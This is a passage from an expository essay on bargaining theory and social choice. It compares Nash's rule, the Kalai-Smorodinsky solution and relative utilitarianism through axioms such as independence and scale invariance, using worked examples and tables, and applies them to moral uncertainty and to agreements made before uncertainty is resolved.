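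Such a group has non-linear preferences, meaning that the value of a mixture isn't the average of the values of its parts. Its preferences are still consistent, because the log-sum formula ensures that the group never prefers A to B and B to A at the same time, and that its preferences never form a cycle. The post *On The Independence Axiom* goes further and argues that dropping independence doesn't make an agent irrational or exploitable. Whether somebody can exploit the group depends on how it makes a sequence of choices, which the formula alone doesn't determine.

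### No benefit of randomization

Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, turns the coin problem into an axiom, which he calls "no benefit of randomization". If a group would choose an outcome when lotteries are unavailable, that outcome must still be among its choices when lotteries become available. Formally, let *S* be the set of outcomes without lotteries, let conv *S* be the same set with all lotteries added, and let *f* be the rule. Then

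*f*(*S*) ⊆ *f*(conv *S*).

Lotteries may introduce new outcomes that are just as good, but never a better one.

In Peitler's example, two parties can reach any pair of utilities between 0 and 1 as long as at least one party gets at most *x*, where 0 < *x* < 1. Without lotteries, the largest product of their utilities is *x*, at (1, *x*) and (*x*, 1). With lotteries, Nash's rule picks only the fair coin toss between those two points, which gives each party (1 + *x*)/2. The product rises by (1 − *x*)²/4, so the rule violates the axiom for every such *x*. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also violates it, because it moves from (*x*, *x*) to the same coin toss.

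We can measure how strongly the group prefers the coin toss by how much of their expected utility both parties would give up to keep it. The ring example is the case *x* = 0.

| Loser's utility *x* | Product without the coin | Each party's utility with the coin | Product with the coin | Largest cut in both utilities that the group would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Anything below 100% |
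| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.6% |

The violation is serious when the loser gets almost nothing and hardly matters when both parties do well either way.

A defender of Nash could reply that his bargaining problems always include lotteries. Peitler acknowledges that his axiom has no force if every feasible set is convex, so only versions of Nash's rule for other sets break it. But the underlying conflict remains even with lotteries. With equal weights, an arbitrator who obeys the expected-utility axioms could toss a coin for the ring, because every lottery over who gets it is equally good. She couldn't consider the toss the only acceptable choice, which it is under Nash's rule, although seeing her toss the coin once wouldn't show which view she held.

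The axiom is also weaker than independence, so a group could satisfy it and still have shifting weights. Peitler describes a rule for which equally good points lie on straight lines that aren't parallel. As a simple case, suppose all utilities are between 0 and 1 and the group ranks points by

(*u*₂ + 1)/(3 − *u*₁).

The points (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) both score 0.5, as does every lottery over them, so the group doesn't benefit from randomizing between them. But if we mix each of them equally with (1, 1), the scores are 0.75 and 0.7. The group is no longer indifferent, so independence fails. For this rule, the ratio of Ann's supporting weight to Bob's equals the score, so she counts for more relative to Bob as the group reaches better outcomes.

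Peitler doesn't require the weights to stay fixed either. He asks only that each choice fit some expected-utility ranking, which can differ from one feasible set to the next, and in his own proposal it does.

### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's argument on the grounds that the independence axiom is unacceptable for groups. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes Diamond's example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. If the government counts them equally, independence makes it indifferent between giving the good to one of them and tossing a coin to decide who gets it. Yet many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

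One person choosing between fruits can ignore events in which the choice makes no difference, but in a group, an event that didn't happen may be why the result is fair. If Ann wins the toss, Bob's consolation is that he would have got the ring had the coin landed the other way. Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, argue more generally that postulates for social decisions should come from societal norms rather than from individual behaviour. On this view, anyone who wants to impose independence on groups must justify it, but the argument doesn't establish which norms a group should adopt.

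Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions. One is a symmetry condition that is weaker than independence: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it must not matter which of them gets a probability of 1/3 and which gets 2/3, or any other pair of probabilities. The other contradicts independence: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries but somebody prefers each of them to the other, a fair coin toss between the two must be strictly better than either. Together with continuity and strong unanimity, these conditions imply that the group maximizes a quadratic function of the individuals' utilities. For two people with positive utilities, one family of such functions is

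*A*(*u*₁² + *u*₂²) + 2*u*₁*u*₂,

where *A* is at least 0 and less than 1. When *A* is 0, this is twice Nash's product. As *A* approaches 1, it approaches the square of *u*₁ + *u*₂, which gives the same ranking as the plain sum.

The family shows how extreme Nash's ranking is. Suppose Ann and Bob can hold a lottery for the ring only at some risk of destroying it. With *A* = 0.5, the group prefers the lottery to giving Bob the ring if each of them has more than about a 41% chance of getting it. With *A* = 0, which is Nash's ranking, any positive chance is enough, so the group would prefer the lottery even if each had a 1% chance and the risk of destroying the ring were 98%. Diamond's example gives us a reason to prefer a fair coin, but not to accept nearly any risk of destroying the ring to get one. However, scale invariance excludes every member of the family except Nash's.

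Epstein and Segal's argument also supports Nash's rule only for two parties. With three parties, the utilities (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have a product of 4. If a lottery gives the first outcome with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, the product of the parties' expected utilities is about 5.33. Swapping the probabilities raises it to about 5.56, so the three-party product violates their symmetry condition.

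### Harsanyi's reply

Epstein and Segal report that Harsanyi, replying to Diamond in 1975, rejected the idea that lotteries make an allocation fairer. He also argued that even if chance had some moral value, we wouldn't need to add any, because accidents of birth and personal history already supply plenty. He asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". He imagined a policy of randomly reassigning people's genes, which most of us wouldn't think better than leaving them as they are.

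Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but draw a different conclusion. Before anyone was born, everybody had an equal claim to the best genes, and nature's lottery gave everybody a chance. Once the lottery is over, the claims are no longer equal, so there is no reason to hold another. They add that utilitarianism does worse here. Suppose surgeons could swap organs safely and at no cost. When somebody's organ fails, we could leave that person with it or force a randomly selected person to swap. A utilitarian would be indifferent, while a group that respects the original lottery would reject the forced swap.

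This answers Harsanyi's examples, but it leaves a gap. Suppose the army needs to draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. If nature's lottery over eye colours already gave both a fair chance, the army can draft the green-eyed one without tossing a coin. Otherwise, it should toss one. The answer depends on when the history of relevant lotteries begins, which Epstein and Segal admit their model doesn't settle.

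Epstein and Segal also consider the worry that a group which likes coin tosses would never stop tossing. Once Ann has won the ring, the choice between her and Bob seems the same as before, so the group should toss again. They reply that Ann's victory has changed the parties' claims, and they illustrate this with Nash's product. Suppose there is one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and both units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives both an expected utility of 7.

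If Ann wins the health, sticking to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving Bob all the money would give 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A group that applied the product afresh would break its promise to Ann. To keep the promise, Epstein and Segal update the function to

*u*₁*u*₂ + 12*u*₁ + 2*u*₂.

The plan now scores 172 and the revision scores 156. If Bob had won the toss, he would have had 12 and Ann would have had 2, so 12 is added to Ann's weight and 2 to Bob's. Ann counts for more after the toss because Bob had the better prospects in the event that didn't happen. The group can therefore stop after one toss, but only if it keeps track of what each person would have had if the toss had gone the other way.

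### Other explanations of the coin's appeal

Peitler suspects that we like the coin for reasons that don't require a group to give up expected utility. For example, people may care about procedures. Bob might prefer losing a public coin toss to watching an arbitrator hand Ann the ring, and Ann might enjoy the ring more if Bob had a chance of getting it. Suppose losing a public toss is worth 0.1 instead of 0 to either of them. The toss then gives each of them 0.55, so it also has a higher equally weighted sum than handing over the ring directly, 1.1 against 1. Peitler therefore asks us to imagine that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret.

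That is a good test, because Nash's rule ranks the toss above a direct award even when the toss is secret. But we also need to know why Bob would mind losing a toss less than losing through a direct award. If it is because he thinks a direct award would be unfair, his feelings depend on a judgment about fairness, and they don't show whether that judgment is correct.

An arbitrator who is exactly indifferent between Ann and Bob can also toss a coin just to break the tie, without valuing the toss for its own sake. But if the ring is worth 1.01 to Ann and 1 to Bob, on a scale that both accept, there is no tie, and maximizing the equally weighted sum gives it to Ann for certain. I suspect many people would still want to toss the coin, and breaking ties can't be their reason.

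Finally, tossing a coin keeps a biased arbitrator from favouring one side. Epstein and Segal describe the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against "partiality and oppression". Peitler sets this reason aside because his theory assumes that the arbitrator is unbiased. That assumption makes sense for an ideal arbitrator, but it doesn't help Ann and Bob decide what to do if they have no arbitrator and each favours themselves. Fear of bias also doesn't explain why someone who trusts the arbitrator completely might still prefer the coin.

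Peitler proposes that fairness means giving everyone equal consideration, which doesn't require equal prospects. He notes that arbitrators at the American Arbitration Association decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak evidence about the ring, since the two sides in a legal dispute seldom have equally good claims. Peitler (2024), in *Ethical Concerns in Economics*, describes a dilemma for the arbitrator, who can't both deal with risk rationally and ensure equal prospects for everyone. He gives up equal prospects, whereas Diamond would give up the independence axiom.

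### Why scale invariance makes the weights move

A rule that is scale invariant can't use fixed positive weights, whether it is Nash's or any other rule that picks points on the Pareto frontier. Suppose a rule selects gains of (*G*₁, *G*₂), with supporting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Now double all of Ann's utilities. Every feasible pair (*g*₁, *g*₂) becomes (2*g*₁, *g*₂), and by scale invariance the rule selects (2*G*₁, *G*₂). If we also halve Ann's weight, nothing happens to the weighted sums:

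(*w*₁/2)(2*g*₁) + *w*₂*g*₂ = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂.

The selected point had the highest weighted sum before, so it still does with the new weights *w*₁/2 and *w*₂. If only one ratio *w*₁/*w*₂ fitted the old point, only half that ratio fits the new one.

At a kink, each doubling of Ann's utilities halves both ends of the range of ratios. For renting out the inherited house, one doubling turns the range of 1/3 to 2 into 1/6 to 1, so a fixed ratio of 1 still works. After three doublings, the range is 1/24 to 1/4, which no longer overlaps with the original.

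The same happens in every problem where Ann and Bob can't both have their best outcome. Suppose one positive ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's worked however we rescaled Ann's utilities. Then the original point would maximize the weighted sum at every positive ratio, including very large and very small ones, so it would have to be the best outcome for both of them. A fixed-weight sum can avoid this problem only by giving one of them a weight of zero, which lets the other decide everything. Unless a group accepts a dictator, it therefore has to choose between scale invariance and independence.

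As with the cake and the pizza, halving Ann's weight is harmless if she has only changed her units. But if her options have become twice as good, halving her weight means that the same gain to her counts for half as much.

In Peitler's example, Ann would pay $100 for an item and Bob would pay $50, but they can't pay each other. It seems reasonable to give the item to Ann. Scale invariance requires the group to treat the problem as if both valued the item at $50, so under Nash's rule they toss a coin. The expected total value is then $75, instead of the $100 from giving the item to Ann. If they could pay each other, Ann would take the item and give Bob $50, and the total would be $100.

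To tell whether Ann's options have improved or her units have changed, the group needs information about something outside the feasible set. Suppose it also records her utility for a banana, which isn't on offer. If that number doubles along with the others, she has changed her units, but if it stays the same while the numbers for her options double, her options have improved. Harsanyi's utility functions cover every outcome in his framework, including the banana, so they contain this information. Nash's rule uses only the feasible utility vectors and the disagreement point, which are identical in the two cases, so it must give the same answer in both.

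A group could keep a record of Ann's utility for the banana and require scale invariance only when her utilities for everything, including the banana, double. This weaker condition prevents arbitrary units from affecting the group's choice without forcing the group to ignore better options. A fixed-weight sum satisfies it if the group halves Ann's weight when her utility for the banana doubles.

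## Weights set by the range of options

Under Nash's rule, Ann and Bob don't know their weights until they have found the bargain. They could instead compute the weights first, from the range of outcomes open to them. Let *m*ᵢ be the largest gain party *i* can get at any feasible point where nobody falls below their disagreement utility. If the party's weight is 1/*m*ᵢ, its weighted gain is its actual gain as a fraction of *m*ᵢ. This fraction is 0 if the party does no better than disagreeing and 1 if it gains *m*ᵢ.

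Two rules use these weights in different ways. Relative utilitarianism maximizes the sum of the fractions,

*g*₁/*m*₁ + … + *g*ₙ/*m*ₙ.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain, *m*ᵢ, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Shapley wanted one set of weights under which the same outcome had the largest weighted sum and equal weighted gains. With the weights fixed at 1/*m*ᵢ, relative utilitarianism maximizes the weighted sum, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equalizes the weighted gains. If one outcome does both, it is also the Nash solution.

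With three or more parties, giving everyone the same fraction of their best outcome can be wasteful. Suppose Ann and Bob share a cake and Carol has a separate gift. Ann and Bob can't both get more than half of their best outcome, so equal fractions would require Carol to throw away half of her gift. A common version of the rule avoids this by making the smallest fraction as large as possible, which lets Carol keep her whole gift.

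### Capping Bob's share

Suppose that Bob can eat at most half of Monday's cake, F₁, so his utility can't exceed 1/2.

| Rule | Whole cake (F₁) | Bob's utility capped at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Relative utilitarianism | any division | (1/2, 1/2) |

Nash's rule keeps the even split because it is still available. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Bob's best outcome is now half as good as Ann's, so he gets half as much as she does, and each gets two-thirds of their best outcome. Before the cap, relative utilitarianism gives Ann and Bob equal weights, so every division of the whole cake has the same score. The cap doubles Bob's weight, so he gets as much cake as the cap allows.

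Both range-based rules break choice consistency. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution no longer selects the even split, although it is still feasible. Relative utilitarianism previously allowed every division, but it now rules out all those that give Ann more than half, although they are still feasible too.

Improving Bob's best outcome entitles him to more under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but lowers his weight under relative utilitarianism. Suppose Ann and Bob are planning a holiday together, and staying at home is worth 0 to both. A trip to the sea is worth (10, 4) and a trip to the mountains is worth (6, 9). Then Bob hears about a chess tournament abroad, worth (0, 15). They can also choose a lottery over these options.

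| Rule | Without the tournament | With the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | (6.6, 8.25) | (6.6, 8.25) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | (7.7, 6.9) | (6, 9) |
| Relative utilitarianism | (6, 9) | (10, 4) |

Under relative utilitarianism, adding the tournament to the options makes Bob lose his trip to the mountains, even though they don't go to the tournament. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced choice consistency with a monotonicity axiom that rules this out. It requires that if new options appear and Ann's best outcome stays as good as before, Bob does not end up worse off.

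### Six axioms for relative utilitarianism

The main argument for relative utilitarianism is that it treats lotteries as an expected-utility maximizer would. Peitler shows that it is the only rule that satisfies the six axioms below, for feasible sets with or without lotteries. He also shows that each axiom is needed, because without it another rule satisfies the remaining five.

| Axiom | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this axiom |
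|---|---|---|
| No benefit of randomization | Adding lotteries never displaces an outcome that the group would have chosen | Nash solution |
| Convexity | If lotteries are available and two outcomes are acceptable, so is any lottery over them | Make the largest fraction as large as possible, then the next largest |
| Efficiency | No other outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody | Never agree on anything |
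| Scale invariance | As in Nash's theorem | Unweighted sum |
| Weak symmetry | If the feasible set looks the same after the parties swap places, so does the set of chosen outcomes | Relative utilitarianism with an extra weight for one party |
| Weak choice consistency | Choice consistency applies only if each party's best outcome stays equally good | A sum whose weights also depend on how well one party can do when another gets its best outcome |

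Symmetry has to be weak because Nash's version can force the parties into an outcome that is worse for both when they can't use lotteries. If their only options are (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the only equal outcome is (0, 0). Weak symmetry allows both of the other outcomes as solutions.

For two parties, the proof resembles Nash's. We choose units so that each party's best outcome is worth 1, and call the largest feasible sum 1 + *x*. We then consider a simpler problem in which the only efficient outcomes are (1, *x*) and (*x*, 1). By efficiency and weak symmetry, the group accepts both. If we add lotteries, it still accepts both, because it doesn't benefit from randomizing. By convexity, it also accepts every point on the line between them, where the utilities add up to 1 + *x*.

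The real feasible set fits inside this enlarged one, touches the line, and has the same best outcome for each party. Weak choice consistency therefore implies that the group accepts exactly the real outcomes on the line, which are those with the largest sum. Scale invariance extends the result to all other units. Nash's proof also encloses the real set in a symmetric one, but his larger set can include outcomes that are better for a party than any in the real set, so he needs full choice consistency.

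Within each feasible set, the group has a linear ranking with weights 1/*m*ᵢ, and this ranking satisfies the independence axiom. But the weights change when somebody's best outcome changes, so the group doesn't have a single linear ranking that applies to all feasible sets, as Harsanyi's theorem requires it to have.

A linear ranking can still select a very unequal outcome. In Steinerberger's example, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0.01, although they could have had about half each. The utilities already run from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism selects that outcome. Peitler's symmetry axiom doesn't prevent this. It applies only when the feasible set is unchanged when the parties swap places, and even then it requires only that if the group may give everything to Ann, it may also give everything to Bob.

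An arbitrator who doesn't know the parties' utilities can still use the scale from 0 to 1. In a game that Peitler designed, everyone proposes an outcome and, for each party, a probability to represent how good that outcome is for them. If all the proposals are the same, the outcome takes effect. If there are two proposals whose probabilities add up to different totals, the arbitrator tests the one with the higher total. Each party in turn can accept the outcome or take a gamble that gives them their favourite outcome with the proposed probability and otherwise leads to disagreement. If the probability proposed for Bob is higher than his utility from the outcome, he prefers the gamble. Given some conditions on the options, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the relative utilitarian ones that are better than disagreement for everybody. But the parties have to know one another's utilities.

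### Four rules compared

The next table compares the rules on three questions. Independence within a set means that a rule accepts exactly the outcomes at the top of some expected-utility ranking of that set.

| Rule | Independence within a set | Choice consistency | Scale invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash solution | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | No | No | Yes |
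| Relative utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes |

Like Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails independence because it ranks a coin toss for the ring strictly above giving the ring to either person. Peitler notes that full choice consistency is incompatible with his other five axioms, so no efficient and symmetric rule can have "yes" in all three columns.

Which property a group should give up depends mainly on whether its utility scales have meaning independent of the options. If the numbers are amounts of money that people would pay, Peitler thinks it reasonable to drop scale invariance and restore full choice consistency, which leads to the unweighted sum. If the units are arbitrary, the group can use each party's best outcome to compare utilities, and it makes more sense to let the comparison change when the best outcomes change.

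### Different exponents for each outcome

Choice consistency has another weakness, which is that losing options can change the parties' bargaining power. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, therefore requires it only when all parties have equally large best gains, in both the original set and the smaller one. He combines this with efficiency, scale invariance, impartiality between the parties and continuity. A rule satisfies all five conditions exactly when it ranks outcomes by a score of the form

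max over *c* of [min over *e* of *c*(*e*) × *x*₁^*e*₁ × … × *x*ₙ^*e*ₙ],

where *x*ᵢ is the fraction *g*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ and the exponents *e*ᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1.

Nakamura explains the formula with an arbitrator who consults several experts. Each expert has a function *c*, which assigns lower numbers to exponents the expert finds more reasonable. The expert calculates the score for every set of exponents and reports the lowest, and the arbitrator uses the highest score reported. Two outcomes in the same feasible set can therefore have different exponents.

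Nash's rule corresponds to a single expert who considers only equal exponents. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution corresponds to an expert who finds all exponents equally reasonable, in which case the lowest score comes from putting all the weight on whoever has the smallest fraction.

We can check that relative utilitarianism belongs to the class as well. It needs many experts, each of whom considers only one set of exponents and assigns it the number

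1/[(*ne*₁)^*e*₁ × … × (*ne*ₙ)^*e*ₙ].

The arbitrator's highest score is then the average of the fractions, and the exponents that produce it are proportional to the fractions. Here are the three rules' scores for an outcome that gives Ann 80% of her largest gain and Bob 40% of his:

| Rule | Ann's exponent | Bob's exponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Nash solution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.57 |
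| Relative utilitarianism | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.60 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends only on the party with the smaller fraction, and relative utilitarianism gives the larger exponent to the party that is already doing better.

One of Nakamura's applications separates relative utilitarianism from Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. An arbitrator chooses between technologies that multiply each person's goods by a fixed factor every year, and the choice must not depend on how many years pass before the arbitrator compares the results. Suppose Ann and Bob start with one unit each, the possible factors are (3, 0.5), (0.5, 3) and (1.9, 1.9), and lotteries aren't allowed. Relative utilitarianism adds up the fractions of their maximum that Ann and Bob each get. After one year, this sum is about 1.27 for the equal option and 1.17 for either unequal one. After two years, it is about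 0.80 for the equal option and 1.03 for the others, so relative utilitarianism switches to an unequal option. The other two rules choose the equal option both times.

### What unchosen options can tell us

Relative utilitarianism changed Ann and Bob's holiday because of a trip they didn't take. One defence of this is that unchosen options carry information. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) borrows Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes an apple from the fruit basket if there are two, but takes nothing if there is only one, because she would rather not take the last apple. The apple she leaves in the basket affects her choice, and we wouldn't call her irrational.

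The other options can matter in this example, but we can account for their effect without giving up choice consistency. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so we can count them as different outcomes. To treat the holiday the same way, we would have to claim that the mountains become a different outcome for Ann or Bob once they know about the tournament. This may be true if Bob would spend the whole trip thinking about chess. But then his utility for the mountains should already be lower, and there is no further reason to reduce his weight.

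Peitler and Schlag take a stronger example from Pearce. A planner has to choose between *x* and *y* for five kindergarten children. Four prefer *x*, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only *y* would cure. If the planner knows only who prefers which option, *x* wins by four to one. To see how much is at stake for each child, the planner also has to consider outcomes that aren't available, such as one in which a different child dies.

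Two proposed rules rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then add the results. Menu contingent utilitarianism sets 0 and 1 at each person's worst and best options on the menu. In bargaining, the menu contains only options that are no worse than disagreement for anyone. Setting contingent utilitarianism instead uses each person's worst and best of all possible options, whether or not they are available now.

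Pearce's example supports the setting rule, which looks beyond the menu, but not the menu rule. On a menu of *x* and *y*, every child's utility is 1 for one option and 0 for the other. The menu rule therefore scores *x* at 4 and *y* at 1, and selects *x*, in which the fifth child dies. If the setting includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing on their scales. The total is then 4 for *x* and nearly 5 for *y*, so the setting rule selects *y*.

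As long as people's preferences and the list of possible options stay the same, the setting rule is a fixed-weight sum, so it satisfies choice consistency. It also satisfies the weaker form of scale invariance, because a change in Ann's units changes her utilities for options that aren't on offer too. But somebody has to decide what belongs in the setting, and that decision can determine the result.

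Consider Peitler and Schlag's example of a monopolist with two groups of customers and no production costs. If the law allows price discrimination, the monopolist charges the more price-sensitive group $20 and the other group $35. If not, everyone pays $30. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that customers would pay and what they do pay:

| | Different prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
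| Surplus of the price-sensitive group | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Surplus of the other group | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Sum of fractions, all prices from $0 up | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Sum of fractions, only these two policies | 1 | 1 |

If the groups are equally large, adding up dollars favours one price, the setting rule favours different prices, and the menu rule ranks the two equally. Peitler and Schlag chose all prices at or above cost as the setting, which is natural in this market, but other decisions have no such obvious limits.

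Renaming the options doesn't affect either rule, but anyone who controls which options count as available or possible can influence the weights. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. They recommend using only their two rules, the menu rule for bargaining and the setting rule for public policy, where governments make one decision after another and should be consistent. This leaves the planner less freedom, but someone still has to draw up the menu or the setting.

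### Where the baseline is

The weights 1/*m*ᵢ also depend on the point from which we measure the gains. Suppose Ann cares about suffering anywhere in the world, while Bob cares only about his own town. Compared with the present, one policy would give them gains of (2, 10) and another (4, 6). If they instead measure from a global catastrophe that would be 10,000 worse than the present for Ann and 2 worse for Bob, the same policies give gains of (10,002, 12) and (10,004, 8).

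| Score | Present situation: (2, 10) | Present situation: (4, 6) | Catastrophe: (10,002, 12) | Catastrophe: (10,004, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of gains | 20 | 24 | 120,024 | 80,032 |
| Sum of fractions | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| Unweighted sum | 12 | 10 | 10,014 | 10,012 |

When gains are measured from the present, Ann's gain is twice as large under the second policy, so both the product and the sum of fractions favour it. When they are measured from the catastrophe, the same 2 units are only 0.02% of Ann's gain, while Bob still faces a large percentage loss, so both scores favour the first policy. The unweighted sum favours the first policy by 2 units from either baseline, because moving the baseline adds the same amount to both totals.

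A group could try to avoid the problem by rescaling everyone's utilities without a baseline. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues against this, because it can leave some parties worse off than they would be with no compromise. Suppose Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 to 10, and each gets 5 without an agreement. An agreement worth 10 to Ann and 4 to Bob has a larger sum of rescaled utilities than one worth 6 to Ann and 7 to Bob, but Bob would be better off refusing it. Relative utilitarianism as defined here excludes such agreements, so it still needs the baseline. The paper leaves the choice of baseline open for its own case, in which the parties can't communicate and there are no negotiations that could fail.

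### Bargaining between moral theories

The baseline is just as hard to identify when the parties are moral theories. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true. They treat each theory as a party whose utilities represent how good the options are according to that theory. They then apply the weighted Nash solution, using the person's credence (degree of belief) in each theory as that theory's exponent.

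The main alternative is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which multiplies each theory's value for an option by the credence in that theory and adds the results. This requires a common scale for the theories. One way to get a common scale is to give them all the same range, which turns the method into a form of relative utilitarianism with credences as additional weights. Bargaining doesn't need a common scale, but it does need a disagreement point, and there is no fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three possibilities:

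- the worst available result for each theory, as judged by that theory;
- a lottery that lets each theory decide with a probability equal to the person's credence in it;
- an outcome fixed in some other way, such as doing nothing.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the credences. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a theory that favours helping people and 1% confident in one that favours helping insects. If the baseline is the worst available result for each theory, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 1% chance of helping insects. Now suppose that under the 1% theory, the baseline is exactly as bad as helping people. Under the 99% theory, it is worse than helping insects by more than 99 times the difference between the two options. The Nash solution is then to help insects for certain, because compared with a baseline that bad, the choice between people and insects hardly matters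 under the 99% theory.

Adding a bad option can also change the decision. In one of their examples, Abdullah has to award a grant. He is unsure whether all sentient animals count morally or only humans do, and we can suppose that he finds the two views equally likely. The last two columns show each application's average score after rescaling both theories to run from 0 to 1 over the applications:

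| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count | Score without the rat study | Score with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat study, since every other application is at least as good on both theories and better on one. But including it makes the differences between the other applications smaller relative to the range on the theory that counts animals, so the grant goes to the cash transfers instead of the disease programme. Nash's rule makes the same switch if the baseline is the worst available result for each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt solve this problem for both methods by ignoring options not on the Pareto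 frontier when they set the range or the baseline. This wouldn't have helped Bob, because his chess tournament was on the frontier.

They consider a different problem more damaging to bargaining. Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die. She also has to choose between donating to reduce the risk of human extinction and donating to help local homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality, whose values appear in that order:

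| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, with the worst available result for each theory as the baseline, then under Nash's rule she tosses a fair coin for each. The expected result is (0, 0). If she treats them as one decision, she lets two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which gives (9, 9). This choice follows each theory on the issue where that theory implies more is at stake. We could tell Jenny always to consider her decisions together, but nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

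Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that maximizing expected choiceworthiness has no direct analogue of this problem if the theories treat the two issues as separable. That is true if the exchange rate between the theories is the same for both decisions, but if Jenny rescales the theories for each decision separately, she has the same problem. If her credence in utilitarianism is 51% and she rescales both theories' values to run from 0 to 1 in each decision, utilitarianism wins both times. She then kills one person and donates to reduce extinction risk, which gives (10, −10). If she rescales only once, over all four combinations of options, she gets (9, 9).

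Bargaining also has an apparent advantage when a donor is torn between two causes. If each theory's value is proportional to the money that its favoured cause receives, splitting the donation never has higher expected choiceworthiness than the better of the two extremes. Nash's rule does favour splitting, which fits many people's inclination. However, it ranks a split equally with a lottery that gives all the money to one cause, with probabilities equal to the shares. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would accept such a lottery, so Nash's rule doesn't really explain the inclination. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They think the best case for bargaining is that it is somewhat less likely to let a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes determine the choice, although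 the insect example shows that a different baseline can remove this protection.

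## Agreeing before or after uncertainty is resolved

Jenny did better when she treated two decisions as one and traded between them. Parties can make the same kind of trade when only one of the decisions will arise, as long as they don't yet know which. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Ann and Bob will share the cake (F₁) or the pizza (F₂). An agreement is ex ante if they make it before learning which feasible set they face, and ex post if they make it afterwards.

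If Ann and Bob wait for the coin and then use Nash's rule, they split whatever they get evenly. Their utilities are (1/2, 1/2) for the cake or (1, 1/2) for the pizza, an average of (0.75, 0.5). Suppose instead they agree beforehand that Bob will get all of the cake if there is a cake, and Ann will get 90% of the pizza if there is a pizza. Their utilities are then (0, 1) or (1.8, 0.1), an average of (0.9, 0.55), which is better for both. Compared with the even splits, Ann has given up half a cake, worth 0.5 to her, for an extra 40% of a pizza, worth 0.8 to her. Bob has made the opposite trade, gaining half a cake, worth 0.5 to him, for 40% of a pizza, worth 0.4 to him.

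The average utilities from each possible plan form a new feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). Its Nash solution is (1, 0.5), which Ann and Bob reach by agreeing that Bob gets the whole cake if there is a cake and Ann gets the whole pizza if there is a pizza. Because this point is a corner, it maximizes the weighted sum for any ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's from 1:1 to 1:2.

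| When they agree | Cake | Pizza | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the toss, by Nash's rule | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1/2) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| Before the toss, on the 90% plan | (0, 1) | (1.8, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.55) |
| Before the toss, by Nash's rule, if failing to agree leaves both with nothing | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Before the toss, by Nash's rule, if failing to agree means bargaining later | (0, 1) | (1.75, 0.125) | (0.875, 0.5625) |

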